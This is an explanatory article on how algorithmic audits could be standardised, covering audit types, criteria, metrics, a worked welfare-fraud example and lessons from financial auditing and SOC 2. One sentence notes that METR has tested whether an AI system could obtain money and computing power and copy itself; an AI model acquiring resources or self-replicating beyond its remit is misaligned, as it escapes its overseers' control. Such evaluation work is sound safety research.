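# Standards for algorithmic audits that allow for differences between systems

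## What is an algorithmic audit, and why would it need a common method?

An algorithmic audit is an independent assessment of an algorithmic system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated expectations. Its purpose is accountability, meaning that someone has to answer for what the auditor finds. These systems rank search results, screen job applicants, remove posts from social media or estimate a shopper's age from a camera image. Companies, regulators, academics and journalists all audit them, and in the early 2020s lawmakers in New York City and the European Union began to require some of these audits. The organisation being audited is called the auditee. An audit standard is an agreed document that sets out how auditors must carry out and report their work.

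Birhane and colleagues define an audit as "any independent assessment of an identified audit target" by means of "an evaluation of articulated expectations", with accountability as its stated or implied aim. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) adopts this definition for its study of forensic DNA software. Accountability is the part that matters most to Jin and colleagues. For them, measuring how well a system performs does not complete an audit, because the auditee must also face consequences or act on the result. The changes the auditee makes in response are called remediation.

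Not everyone uses the word this way. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) reviewed 62 audits and included only empirical studies that looked for harmful behaviour in publicly used systems, which ruled out research into how a company had designed its algorithm. *Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2021) reserves the term for tests from the outside, without access to a system's internals. The DRCF's *Auditing algorithms*, a 2022 discussion paper, uses "audit" for almost any assessment, from reading a company's policies to inspecting its source code. The DRCF is the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, through which the UK's regulators for competition, financial services, data protection and communications work together. Because the definitions differ so much, a customer who is told only that a product has passed an audit learns very little.

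Three related activities are often called audits: benchmark tests, impact assessments and certification. A benchmark test scores a system on a fixed set of tasks. An auditor may use the score as evidence, but somebody still has to decide what score the system needs for a particular use, and who must act if it falls short. In an impact assessment, an organisation, often through its own staff, sets out what harm a system might do and how to prevent it. Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK's *Examining the Black Box* (2020) treated audits and impact assessments as the two options that policy discussion turned to most often, and German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* warns that the word "audit" in laws sometimes means only a self-assessment of this kind. Certification means issuing a mark or certificate to say that a system, process or organisation meets a standard. It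 always requires a standard and may rest on an audit, but an audit can also end in a list of faults and no certificate.

### Origins in the study of discrimination

The method descends from field experiments in social science. Researchers send a process two inputs that differ in one respect, such as the apparent race of an applicant, and compare the results. In a 2004 experiment that Metaxa and colleagues describe, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés, and applicants with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Such studies have measured discrimination in housing and employment for decades, and *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) places them in a tradition of activism and participatory research. The Harvard professor Latanya Sweeney applied the approach to software after a search for her own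 name produced an advertisement that hinted at an arrest record. She collected the advertisements that Google displayed for more than 2,000 names and found them up to 25% more likely to suggest an arrest when the name was typical of Black Americans. The cause remained uncertain, since advertisers might have targeted those names or Google's system might have learned which wording drew more clicks.

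### Who carries out the audit

In a first-party audit, the organisation checks itself. Banks have long done this with their statistical models, calling it model risk management. Insiders have the best access but the least independence, and DRCF notes that outsiders find it hard to judge these audits because companies seldom publish them. Jin and colleagues still use the term "audit" for studies in which forensic laboratories test software they intend to use themselves, so independence is better understood as a matter of degree.

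A second-party audit is done by a contractor or customer with a stake in the auditee. In 2018, Facebook commissioned one on its civil rights record from Laura Murphy, a former American Civil Liberties Union official, and the lawyer Megan Cacace. Their 89-page report of July 2020 was severe, and counted the decision to leave up certain posts by President Trump among "significant setbacks for civil rights". Facebook's chief operating officer replied that the company would adopt more of their proposals, but not all of them. According to the German Marshall Fund, the auditors were independent enough, but nothing obliged Facebook to change.

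A third-party audit is done by someone independent of the organisation being audited. For example, journalists at the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, by comparing its predictions with what happened over the following two years. Audits required by law can be harder to classify. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to have a yearly audit by an independent organisation and forbids fees that depend on the result, but the platform chooses the auditor. In *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) ask whether an accountancy firm that also audits a platform's finances would readily publish a damning report on the platform's algorithms.

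### What an auditor has to settle

The remaining terms are easiest to learn from one case. DRCF gives the example of a supermarket chain that uses facial recognition to decide which customers need an age check before they buy alcohol. The details below are invented.

A criterion is a condition that the system must meet, stated precisely enough for an auditor to judge whether it does. For example, the system must not pass under-age customers as adults more often in one ethnic group than in another. The metric is the quantity used to test the criterion, here the share of under-18s in each group that the system classifies as adults. The threshold is the value that separates a pass from a fail, such as a gap of two percentage points between any two groups.

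Scope means the components, uses, groups of people and period that the audit covers. The supermarket audit might cover the software and the cashiers who can overrule it, in every UK branch, for six months. Leaving out the cashiers would make the audit cheaper, but it would show little about who gets served, and regulators care about the whole decision, not only the software's part. The operating range is the set of inputs and conditions for which someone has shown that the system performs acceptably, such as faces without masks in normal shop lighting. Materiality is the size at which an error would change the auditor's conclusion. A faulty camera model in half the branches would be material, though a single faulty camera probably would not.

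The level of assurance is the confidence that the auditor's conclusion is meant to give, based on the evidence behind it. Someone who tested thousands of images and watched the tills can offer more assurance than someone who read the supplier's manual. The Digital Services Act requires a "reasonable" level. Terzis and colleagues point out that this phrase has no firm definition, except that it means less than absolute assurance, since an auditor can follow every rule and still miss a serious problem. In financial auditing, the reasons include sampling, difficult estimates, clever fraud and the need to keep audits affordable. Auditors of algorithms can also miss problems because nobody can test every possible input, and because some companies retrain their models weekly or even daily, after which earlier measurements may no longer hold.

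### Ways of gathering evidence

The DRCF distinguishes governance audits, which examine policies and oversight; empirical audits, which measure a system's effects through its inputs and outputs; and technical audits, which examine data, code and methods. If a platform uses software to detect hate speech, a governance audit would check whether the company's definition agrees with the law and when a human reviews the software's decisions. In an empirical audit, auditors might create simulated users, post harmful, harmless and ambiguous messages, and record which ones disappear. In a technical audit, specialists would study the training data and the goal the developers set for the model. A platform could do well in one of these audits and badly in another.

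The table sets out the main techniques and draws largely on the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* (2021).

| Technique | What it can show | What it cannot show, or shows badly |
|---|---|---|
| Code review | What the designers intended and, in machine learning, what goal the system pursues | Effects on users; large codebases also defeat most individual readers |
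| Interviews with staff, and internal documents | Company policy, oversight and the handling of errors | Whether the system behaves as the policy says |
| User surveys | A rough picture of problems that deserve a closer look | Causes; people also misremember, or give the answer they think is wanted |
| Scraping (a program collects what web pages display) | How often certain content appears, and differences between groups or search terms | Why it appears; a small change of page layout can break the program |
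| Direct queries through a programming interface | Much the same as scraping, with less effort | Anything that the company leaves out of the interface |
| Automated test accounts ("sock puppets") | What a user with a given profile may encounter | The experience of real people, for whom the accounts are only a proxy |
| Crowdsourcing (real users record what they see) | What different kinds of user actually encounter | Use on mobile phones, since by 2021 researchers had made the method work only on desktop computers |

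The Ada Lovelace Institute considers none of the technical methods enough for an inspection on its own; a regulator also needs evidence about a company's policies and internal processes. Researchers have mostly worked with less than this, without access to companies' data and code, and Bandy singled out code review as a method that auditors had neglected. An auditor working from outside can establish that a disparity exists without being able to say what produces it or how to fix it, as Sweeney's study shows.

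### A market without agreed standards

In 2022 DRCF reported that, outside highly regulated sectors such as health and aviation, algorithmic auditing lacked specific rules and standards, and anyone could enter the market without a check on the quality of their work. People in the industry feared a "wild west", and some found existing standards vague, with few principles that an auditor could turn into a test. DRCF concluded that an audit without commonly agreed standards can offer advice but cannot provide assurance. Its evidence came from 14 expert interviews and two workshops, chiefly with people who already had an interest in auditing. That is good evidence of practitioners' worries, but DRCF did not count how many audits followed a standard or how many were poor.

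The market has since grown faster than its rules. According to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), 524 companies were working in AI assurance in the UK, a field that includes auditing and other ways of evaluating AI systems and communicating whether they deserve trust. The government described the quality of their services as unclear and the technical standards as unfinished. It also warned that certifying particular audit processes too early might suggest a consensus that does not exist.

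In July 2025 BSI, the UK's national standards body, announced ISO/IEC 42006, the first international standard for organisations that certify AI management systems, and repeated the "wild west" warning (BSI, 2025). The standard sets requirements for these certifiers, who check whether a company manages its AI responsibly under an earlier standard, ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO, 2025). It helps settle who may issue such a certificate, but does not cover how to test a given hiring tool or age-check camera. Esther Mallowah, who leads technology policy at the accountancy body ICAEW and sits on BSI's AI committee, welcomed the standard in ICAEW's *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* but observed that no comprehensive framework for AI assurance exists. In June 2026 the UK government and BCS, the professional body for computing, launched a consortium on AI assurance (Computer Weekly, *UK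 government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium*, 2026). Under the government's 2025 plan, the consortium's first tasks included a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills that AI assurance requires.

Auditors and their clients choose the audit method. Techniques differ in cost and in the risk they pose to a company's reputation, and Terzis and colleagues found few if any studies that compare how well they work on social media. They call the choice "a commercial decision with unclear impacts on audit results". Under the EU's detailed rules, the platform first proposes the "benchmarks", the criteria for judging whether it complies. An auditor with reservations about them can still return a verdict of "positive with comments". If some auditors are more demanding than others, a platform has a reason to hire a less demanding one. The evidence for this argument comes from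 the text of the law, companies' submissions to consultations and the services that auditors advertise. It includes no documented case of a platform acting on this incentive.

Auditors' own interests also affect what they test. METR, a non-profit, has tested whether an AI system could obtain money and computing power and copy itself, while a commercial tool, Fiddler Auditor, measures how robust a model is. Both tests may be useful, but a good result on one is not evidence of a good result on the other.

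Uniform rules would make audits easier to compare. If every auditor of age-check cameras used the same criterion, metric and scope, a supermarket could compare two products directly, and auditors would have less room to compete by being lenient. But the same test may be useless for another system. An audit of a camera that guesses ages should obviously measure gaps in error rates between ethnic groups, whereas for a system that recommends videos, it may be more urgent to check what children are shown. The depth of an audit should vary as well. DRCF considers that a full technical audit may suit medical screening, where patients' health is at stake, but would be unnecessary in most settings. A workable standard therefore has to permit some system-specific variation, meaning differences in criteria, metrics, thresholds, test data or access that reflect real differences between systems and their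 uses. However, each permitted difference also gives the organisation being audited room to choose a test it expects to pass.

Getting this balance wrong can leave the public worse off than having no audit. The German Marshall Fund uses the term "audit-washing", by analogy with greenwashing, for using a weak or narrow audit to lend credibility to an inadequate system. One of its examples is the outside assessment that the US Federal Trade Commission often requires from companies that settle privacy cases. These assessments measure a firm against its own goals, not an external standard. Google submitted one that suggested perfect compliance, even though courts had ruled against the company several times during the same period, including in cases that suggested it had broken federal wiretapping law.

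An agreed standard is the usual remedy for audit-washing, but it can make it worse. Jin and colleagues cite research on New York City's hiring law suggesting that an audit can satisfy the law and still assess bias incompletely. Their own study found five forensic software audits that complied with a loosely worded standard but fell short of its aims. Forensic laboratories already cite compliance with that standard when they ask judges to admit the software's results as evidence.

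## What should an audit method specify for every system?

A common method can specify the order of the work and which decisions an auditor must record, while the decisions themselves differ between systems. Researchers and auditors have published several such procedures since 2020, and these differ more in terminology than in content.

An invented case helps to compare them. A welfare office uses a model to choose claims for fraud checks. The model gives every claim a score, and each month the office sends the 1,000 highest-scoring of 10,000 claims to its investigators. It withholds payment on those claims until the investigators finish, so an honest claimant may go weeks without money. The claimants belong to two groups, A and B.

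### The criterion audit and four other designs

Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, come closest to a ready-made standard. In their "criterion audit", an independent outsider determines whether a system meets the requirements of a law or another agreed text. Each criterion has to be a condition that an auditor can verify or observe, and it has to allow an unambiguous opinion from evidence that the auditor can obtain during the audit. The system complies only if it meets all the criteria together. The criteria must be public, the auditors need standard training and accreditation, and at least part of the result must be public too. The work has five steps:

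1. The auditor learns how the system works, through a questionnaire or interviews.
2. The auditee submits documents for each criterion. The auditor asks for more where necessary and forms a provisional opinion.
3. The auditor checks that the evidence is true, for example by reading communication logs or watching staff repeat a calculation, and reaches a final opinion.
4. The auditor publishes a report in a standard format.
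5. The system receives a certificate that records the outcome.

All six authors work for BABL AI, a company that has used the method since 2022 for the bias audits that New York City requires of hiring tools. Their praise for its efficiency therefore deserves some caution, and less weight than their admissions about its weaknesses.

The other designs serve different purposes. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) is for companies that audit their own products before launch. It describes a five-stage audit: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. Each stage has its own required documents. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) draws on a study of 390 audit tools and interviews with 35 practitioners, mostly in North America. It sorts audit work into seven stages: discovering harms, identifying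 standards, getting access through official channels, collecting data independently, analysing performance, communicating results and advocating for change.

Galdon Clavell wrote *Checklist for AI Auditing* (January 2023) for the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities. The checklist does not necessarily reflect the board's official position. The newest design, *A cross-domain framework for auditing algorithms* (Harpenau, Abbasi and Wiewiorra, 2025), comes from the German research institute WIK. It derives a sequence of steps from studies of platforms that fail to remove harmful content and platforms that favour their own products.

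A fixed procedure is useful even when systems differ, because an auditee that dislikes a finding will often attack the method, and this is harder to do when the method was settled beforehand. Raji and colleagues point to tax auditing, where several international surveys found that a fixed and vetted method was among the most effective ways to persuade companies to respect the results and pay in full. But in a survey of 152 algorithm audit practitioners by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, which Ojewale and colleagues cite, only 7% used a standardised framework for the whole audit.

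### Scoping

An audit of the welfare model could cover the formula that produces the scores, the software around it, or everything that happens to a claim until the office pays or refuses. Galdon Clavell calls these the model, the system and the process. The auditor drafts a map of how they connect, and the developers complete and confirm it. As with the supermarket's cashiers, the audit should cover the whole process, because the harm to claimants occurs when the office stops a payment, not when the model produces a score.

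A standard should require the auditor to record the version of the system, its settings, the decision it feeds, the people it affects and the period covered. The auditor should also list what the audit leaves out, and why. Here the scope is version 3 of the model, the cut-off at 1,000 claims, the investigators' use of the flags, the suspension of payments, and all claims received in March. The cut-off matters because a different one would produce different error rates. For hiring tools, Lam and colleagues require the auditee to disclose every setting that a user can change, identify those that affect outcomes and justify their default values. Without such a rule, the office could pass the audit with one cut-off and then use another.

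An auditor can't examine everything, so they also need a way to decide what to examine most closely. *Pragmatic auditing* (Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues, 2024) bases that decision on risk. It divides the life of a machine-learning system into four phases: formalisation (stating what the system should do), data management, model management and deployment. The auditor selects the steps that matter for the system, then takes the questions attached to those steps from a bank based on an EU self-assessment list. The auditor uses the answers to identify the main ethical concerns.

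The auditors tried this on two projects within their own consortium. One was software that recommends settings for a safety component. They left out data management because the data came from older infrastructure that had already faced scrutiny, and they could no longer obtain some of the data and models from development. The other was a robot that helps elderly people with rehabilitation exercises, for which much of the documentation did not exist yet. In both cases they marked on a diagram which steps they had and had not audited. They compare this "audit coverage" to how programmers measure how much of their code is tested. Marking the diagram takes little effort, and readers can see from it what "audited" means in a given case. The two pilots show that the procedure is workable, but they cannot show that it picks out the right risks.

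Raji and colleagues show how auditors can ask the same questions about different systems and let the risk determine the audit's depth. They apply their framework to two invented products, a tool that screens for child abuse and a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. A false alarm from the screening tool can separate a family, and a missed case can end in a child's death. With the photo booth, the worst outcome is an unhappy customer, although asking the same questions shows that it may exclude autistic people and people with different customs about smiling.

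A risk assessment tends to identify risks that somebody already had in mind. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US non-profit, places audits on a spectrum from exploratory to specific and says that broad exploration can uncover harms nobody foresaw (CDT, 2025). Many of the practitioners whom Ojewale and colleagues interviewed wanted to involve affected people for this reason, but often lacked the tools to do so. In the welfare case, an auditor might learn only from a claimant that a suspended payment also puts a tenancy at risk. Although a standard cannot list such harms in advance, it can require the auditor to consult affected people before settling the scope and to record who was consulted.

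### Setting criteria

"The model must treat claimants fairly" is too vague to be a criterion. *AI auditing* (2024) describes a range of expectations, from a set of named principles to a precise threshold such as the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb for hiring under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Vague expectations worry auditors. One civil society auditor interviewed by Ojewale and colleagues had watched lawmakers write audits into policy and asked, "What are we auditing for?"

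Suppose the welfare auditor lets the share of honest claims that the model flags differ between groups by a factor of at most 1.25. The threshold is based on the four-fifths rule, since 1 divided by 0.8 is 1.25. The metric covers only honest claims because the scoping showed that honest claimants suffer when the office stops their money.

A standard should require this reasoning to be written down and dated before the first test. Harpenau and colleagues warn of p-hacking, the practice of trying many analyses until one gives the desired result. If the office can choose its metric after testing, it can calculate five and publish the most flattering one.

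Lam and colleagues' criteria show how far an audit method can remove ambiguity. They wrote 14 for the New York law: eight on the statistical analysis of disparities, three on governance and three on risk assessment. Some leave almost no room for argument, such as the requirement that the data fall within one year of the analysis. Many others require a "justification" of why a dataset or definition is appropriate, which an auditor needs expertise to judge. When a group's rate falls below 80% of the favoured group's, the auditee must explain why the group is at a disadvantage, so a tool with a large disparity can apparently still meet the criterion if the explanation is good enough.

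These criteria mostly establish whether the auditee analysed its tool properly, not whether the tool treats people fairly. The New York law does not require a tool to pass a fairness test. A general standard should require separate verdicts on the quality of the analysis and the fairness of the tool, because most readers will take "passed" to mean that the tool is fair.

The designs also differ in where their criteria come from. Lam and colleagues derive them from a law or published standard. Raji and colleagues use the company's own declared principles because no universal standard exists, but Benbouzid and colleagues doubt that such an audit can discover whether a system is ethical. An interviewee at a large technology company suggested to Ojewale and colleagues a compromise with three levels of guidance: "must" for a legal minimum in non-technical language, "should" for precise ways to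 comply, and "could" for best practice. For welfare, the "must" would forbid placing a much heavier burden on one group's honest claimants, and the factor of 1.25 would be one approved way to show compliance. This arrangement suits a standard for many kinds of system because the duty stays the same while the technical means of meeting it can vary.

### Collecting evidence

Lam and colleagues describe two ways to obtain evidence: direct assessment, in which the auditor tests the system, and indirect verification, in which the auditee runs the tests and the auditor checks the work. They favour indirect verification, partly because it saves effort when a company already has an internal audit team, and partly because auditors who run the tests themselves may not judge them impartially. They concede that direct assessment protects better against rubber-stamping. The argument about impartiality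 is not wholly convincing, since under indirect verification the people who built the welfare model could choose which claims to analyse and which results to submit. A standard that permits both methods should at least require the auditor to repeat the decisive calculation on data that the auditor selected.

Documents have a similar weakness, because an auditor who has only the developers' disclosures must trust them. Benbouzid and colleagues distinguish these disclosures from what an auditor can examine by querying the system or its database. In Galdon Clavell's checklist, the auditor records whether documents such as an impact assessment or a data-sharing agreement are available, with a link or a justification. The checklist also includes questions about whether every version has a history, whether the developers documented their data sources, and whether error rates differ between categories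 of people.

The documents an audit needs are often missing. Raji and colleagues let auditors ask the product team to write them retrospectively, or write the documents themselves. That may work inside a company, but an outside auditor who writes the auditee's documents will later be judging their own work. For outside audits, it would be safer to count a criterion without evidence as "not assessed" and never as "met".

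The welfare audit needs evidence that most offices lack about whether the claims the model did not flag were honest. Investigators normally see only flagged claims. For this audit, they investigated all 10,000 claims from March without seeing the scores, and found 9,500 honest claims and 500 fraudulent ones. The office could have used its ordinary records to calculate how many flags were correct, but it would have had to guess how many of the remaining claims were honest. The available evidence can therefore determine which metric an audit uses before anyone has discussed the choice. Harpenau and colleagues recommend listing possible data sources to establish which metrics an auditor can calculate.

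The office must also know who belongs to which group. If it guesses from names or addresses, some guesses will be wrong. Lam and colleagues require an auditee that infers group membership to disclose the method, justify it and carry the resulting error through to the final figures.

### Testing

Group A made 5,700 honest claims, and the model wrongly flagged 285 of them, or 5%. Group B made 3,800, and the model wrongly flagged 380, or 10%. Group B's rate is twice Group A's, and the limit is 1.25 times, so the model fails.

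Chance is not a plausible explanation, because the 95% confidence interval for the factor runs from about 1.7 to 2.3. A smaller audit would be less reliable. With 60 honest claims from group A and 40 from group B, the same percentages would mean three wrong flags in group A and four in group B, and two fewer in group B would turn the fail into a pass. Lam and colleagues prescribe one significance test for samples of 30 or more and another for smaller ones, and they ask for error margins. An auditee may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the sample, but must justify this and still disclose the group's size and rate. Without such rules, luck can decide the verdict when the sample is small, or an auditee can leave out an inconvenient group without saying so.

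The choice of metric matters even more. Suppose group A made 215 fraudulent claims and the model flagged 144 of them, while group B made 285 and the model flagged 191. The table applies the same limit of 1.25 to five metrics.

| Metric | Group A | Group B | Factor | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest claims wrongly flagged | 285 of 5,700 (5.0%) | 380 of 3,800 (10.0%) | 2.00 | Fail |
| All claims flagged | 429 of 5,915 (7.3%) | 571 of 4,085 (14.0%) | 1.93 | Fail |
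| Honest claims left alone | 5,415 of 5,700 (95.0%) | 3,420 of 3,800 (90.0%) | 1.06 | Pass |
| Flagged claims that were fraudulent | 144 of 429 (33.6%) | 191 of 571 (33.5%) | 1.00 | Pass |
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 144 of 215 (67.0%) | 191 of 285 (67.0%) | 1.00 | Pass |

If a model wrongly flags 10% of honest claims from one group and 5% from another, the first rate is twice the second, but the shares of honest claims left alone, 90% and 95%, are nearly equal. The verdict therefore depends on which outcome the auditor counts, so a criterion that limits a ratio must name the outcome. Galdon Clavell suggests starting with both the ratio and the difference between groups. The difference here is five percentage points for either outcome, but it needs its own threshold, because a limit of two points would fail the model and a limit of ten would pass it.

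The office might prefer to report that about a third of its flags are correct in either group, so that a flag means the same for everyone. That is true, and simple arithmetic shows how it can be true of a model that fails the original criterion. In each group,

wrong flags ÷ honest claims = (frauds ÷ honest claims) × (share of frauds flagged) × (wrong flags ÷ correct flags).

The last two factors are almost equal across the groups. In both, the model catches 67% of frauds and makes about two wrong flags for every correct one. But there are 3.8 frauds per 100 honest claims in group A and 7.5 in group B, so the rate of wrong flags is also about twice as high in group B. When groups differ in their rate of fraud, a model that makes mistakes cannot equalise all these measures. Harpenau and colleagues review research which found that the common definitions of fairness conflict in this way except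 in special cases.

They also report an argument by Corbett-Davies and colleagues that would support the office. If risk is distributed differently in two groups, error rates can differ even when the scores are sound, so an auditor should check whether a given score means the same risk in each group before calling for changes. The reply is that an honest person in group B is still twice as likely to lose income for a time, despite having done nothing to raise the group's fraud rate. The disagreement is about who should bear the harm from the model's mistakes, which no statistical test can settle. Raji and colleagues similarly regard the choice between avoiding false alarms and avoiding missed cases as a question of values that the organisation has to state. A standard can require the organisation to state those values and report results on the main rival metrics.

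Even when a system clearly fails, the cause is still unknown. To attribute the gap to one factor, Harpenau and colleagues would vary only that factor. For example, the auditor could score the same claims again with different postcodes and see how many flags change. Harpenau and colleagues also recommend repeating the analysis under other assumptions and with some of the data removed. If the factor of 2 disappeared when one unusual district was removed, the office would need to find out what was different about that district.

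The scope included the investigators, but an auditor can learn little about them from error rates. In their pilot with the safety component, Benbouzid and colleagues proposed shuffling the software's ranked recommendations to find out whether engineers follow whichever one is listed first. The welfare auditor could add some randomly chosen claims to the investigators' list and see whether they treat these as suspect too. A standard for all systems would be unlikely to prescribe this test. Benbouzid and colleagues let auditors design their own tests where the existing ones fall short, but acknowledge that this makes audits harder to compare. A sensible answer is for every auditor of a given type of system to run the same core tests and report any additional ones separately.

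### Judging

A system must meet every criterion to pass a criterion audit, so the welfare model fails for missing one, even if it meets all the others. Real results are often less clear. An auditor would have to judge whether a factor of 1.27 is material, for example, and will lack the evidence to reach any verdict on some criteria.

Financial auditors can give four types of opinion, each with a defined meaning. One of them, the disclaimer, requires the auditor to explain why they express no opinion. Lam and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI, and they fear that even a plain pass or fail may be hard to interpret. A standard that offers only "pass" and "fail" also pressures auditors to choose one when they lack the evidence to do so. If the investigators had checked only the flagged claims, for example, they could not honestly have given an opinion on wrongful flags.

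Judgement also allows some auditors to be lenient, and companies have a reason to prefer them. People in finance call the search for a lenient auditor "opinion shopping". Lam and colleagues note that an auditing firm takes a business risk if it adopts stricter independence rules than the law requires. More exact criteria would reduce the problem, but nobody can anticipate every system when writing them. Benbouzid and colleagues mention an approach that keeps some flexibility, in which the developers write a structured argument for why their system is good enough to use and the auditor challenges the argument's assumptions and evidence. A standard could require such an argument wherever it leaves a choice open. Another auditor could then see which step was weak, which is impossible when the file contains only a conclusion.

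### Reporting

Under Lam and colleagues' procedure, every report must show whether the system met each criterion, the final outcome and the auditor's formal opinion. Their list of standard contents also includes what was in and out of scope, a description of the algorithm, the responsibilities of auditor and auditee, a statement on the auditor's independence, the level of assurance and a summary of the work. The auditee may see a draft, but only to correct factual errors and significant omissions.

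If an audit method doesn't fix what a report must contain, the report can be accurate and still mislead. The welfare office could publish only the sentence "flags are equally accurate for both groups". If the contents were fixed, it would have to disclose that the model failed the criterion on wrongful flags, with a ratio of 2 against a limit of 1.25. It would also have to state that the test covered all claims from March and used a cut-off of 1,000. Harpenau and colleagues would add enough detail about the data work for other researchers to repeat it, and an account of how the auditor's choices affected the results.

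Galdon Clavell asks for a public report and a fuller internal one that can stay private. Few tools so far help auditors with reporting. Of the tools that Ojewale and colleagues collected, more than 180 helped with identifying standards and more than 110 with analysing performance, but only two with communicating audit results.

### Following up

The criterion audit ends with a certificate, and the published procedure does not set a date for the next audit or describe what happens after a failure. Galdon Clavell, by contrast, requires the public report to propose when to repeat the audit and which metrics to use, and later reports must show that the developers are still testing for bias. Under Benbouzid and colleagues' design, either a date or an event, such as use in a new social setting or a build-up of complaints, can trigger the next audit, and the auditee should carry out the recommended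 changes before then. Ojewale and colleagues treat advocacy as a separate stage, and *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025), which builds on their stages, requires sanctions.

For the welfare office, a follow-up rule would limit the verdict to version 3 at its present cut-off and require a new test if either changes. The retest should use the original metric on new claims. Otherwise the office could appear to solve the problem by switching to the share of flags that are correct, while still flagging just as many honest claimants. The rule would not cover how to repair the model, which is part of remediation.

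### What the designs agree on

The agreement between these designs is weaker evidence than it looks. Raji is also an author of the study by Ojewale and colleagues, and Lam, Benbouzid and Harpenau and their colleagues all cite the 2020 framework. None of the designs compares audits that followed its steps with audits that did not. Still, they were written for different users, and between them they support the following minimum contents:

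- **Scope:** the system, its intended use, the people it affects, and the parts that the audit covers.
- **Harms:** the specific ways in which the system could hurt someone, as a guide to what to test.
- **Expectations:** the law, principles or other standard against which the auditor assesses the system.
- **Evidence:** the documents and data behind the findings, and where they came from.
- **Metrics:** the quantities measured, with reasons for choosing them.
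- **Results:** a written report that puts the findings in context.

A fixed threshold is not on the list, and neither is a single measure of fairness. The designs differ on these points:

- **Who sets the expectations:** a lawmaker or standards body for Lam and colleagues, the company itself for Raji and colleagues.
- **Who may audit:** Lam and colleagues insist on an independent outsider, Raji and colleagues use employees from outside the product team, and Benbouzid and colleagues accept either.
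- **Who runs the tests:** usually the auditee in Lam and colleagues' version, and the auditor in Galdon Clavell's.
- **Whether there must be a verdict:** Lam and colleagues require one, while Harpenau and colleagues' process ends with findings and their limitations.
- **Whether the auditor proposes repairs:** Galdon Clavell and Benbouzid and colleagues expect it, but Lam and colleagues' procedure has no such step.
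- **Who sees the results:** the public, at least in part, for Lam and colleagues and Galdon Clavell, and mainly the company's own staff for Raji and colleagues.
- **When the audit ends:** with a certificate for Lam and colleagues, and with preparations for the next round for Galdon Clavell and Benbouzid and colleagues.

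## How do older audit fields combine fixed rules with differences between systems?

Accountants, computer-security laboratories and medical regulators judged very different things under common rules long before anyone audited algorithms. The same accountant may examine a bank one month and a chain of bakeries the next, and investors expect both reports to mean the same thing. The fields differ in what they allow to vary: how much the auditor tests, how a company protects itself, which requirements apply, the type of product, or what may change later. All of them have weaknesses that a standard for algorithms could inherit.

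### Financial auditing

Financial audit standards fix the procedure, the rules on independence and the forms of opinion an auditor may give. The amount and direction of testing vary from company to company, and the auditor decides both using the concepts of materiality and risk.

An error in a company's accounts is material if it could reasonably influence people who rely on those accounts. The international standard doesn't set a figure, but it gives 5% of pre-tax profit as an example for a manufacturer. A manufacturer that earns £20 million before tax would then have a materiality threshold of £1 million. The auditor plans the tests around a lower figure, perhaps £700,000, because several smaller errors can add up to a material one. Staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission warned in 1999 that even a small error can be material, for example if it turns a loss into a profit or hides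 an illegal payment.

Risk assessment tells the auditor where to look. Textbooks express it as a product:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk.

Audit risk is the chance that the auditor approves accounts that contain a material error. Inherent risk is the chance that such an error arises, control risk is the chance that the company's own checks miss it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests miss it. Suppose the auditor accepts an audit risk of 5%. If the bakeries' takings have an inherent risk of 50% and a control risk of 40%, the auditor can accept a detection risk of 25%, since 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.05. The bank's loans are harder to value. If they have an inherent risk of 100% and a control risk of 50%, the detection risk has to fall to 10%, which takes much more testing. In practice auditors mostly rate risks as high or low instead of multiplying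 them, but they still test more where the other risks are higher, so that readers can be equally confident in both audits.

An auditor of the welfare-fraud model could use both ideas. A few wrongly recorded claims would be material only if they could move the ratio between the two groups across the limit of 1.25. If the office guesses which group each person belongs to and never checks, the auditor should spend more time on those guesses than on the dates of the claims.

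Clients can put pressure on judgements like these. Enron, the US energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit of 2000 and $27 million for other services. In the 1997 audit, Andersen proposed corrections of $51 million. Enron refused to make them, and Andersen approved the accounts anyway. The corrections were almost half of the $105 million profit Enron had reported for that year. But Andersen had to judge which profit figure to compare them with, and it chose one that suited Enron. Its chief executive, Joseph Berardino, later told Congress that the auditors had used a "normalized" profit, which left out the year's unusual charges, and that the corrections were less than 8% of that.

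In 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, and made a committee of independent board members responsible for hiring them, though the company still pays. Lam and colleagues accept that companies may also pay for audits of their algorithms, provided there are rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest. The UK has a less burdensome protection: since 2013, auditors of major listed companies have had to publish their materiality figure. Enron's investors could have disputed the 8% figure if it had been published.

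### SOC 2 and the certification of AI agents

A business that hands its payroll to an outside provider can't easily inspect the provider's security, but it can ask for a System and Organization Controls (SOC) report. These reports have existed since 2011. Journal of Accountancy (2026), the magazine of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), describes them as accountants' examinations of such providers' controls over customer data.

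The AICPA fixes the criteria for SOC 2, the type of report that deals with information systems. These cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every report has to include security, and the company chooses which of the others to add. The company also designs its own controls, so one provider may keep unauthorised people out with hardware keys and another with passwords and codes sent to a phone. The accountant decides how to test whether the controls satisfy the criteria and, in the more thorough version of the report, whether they worked over a period of months.

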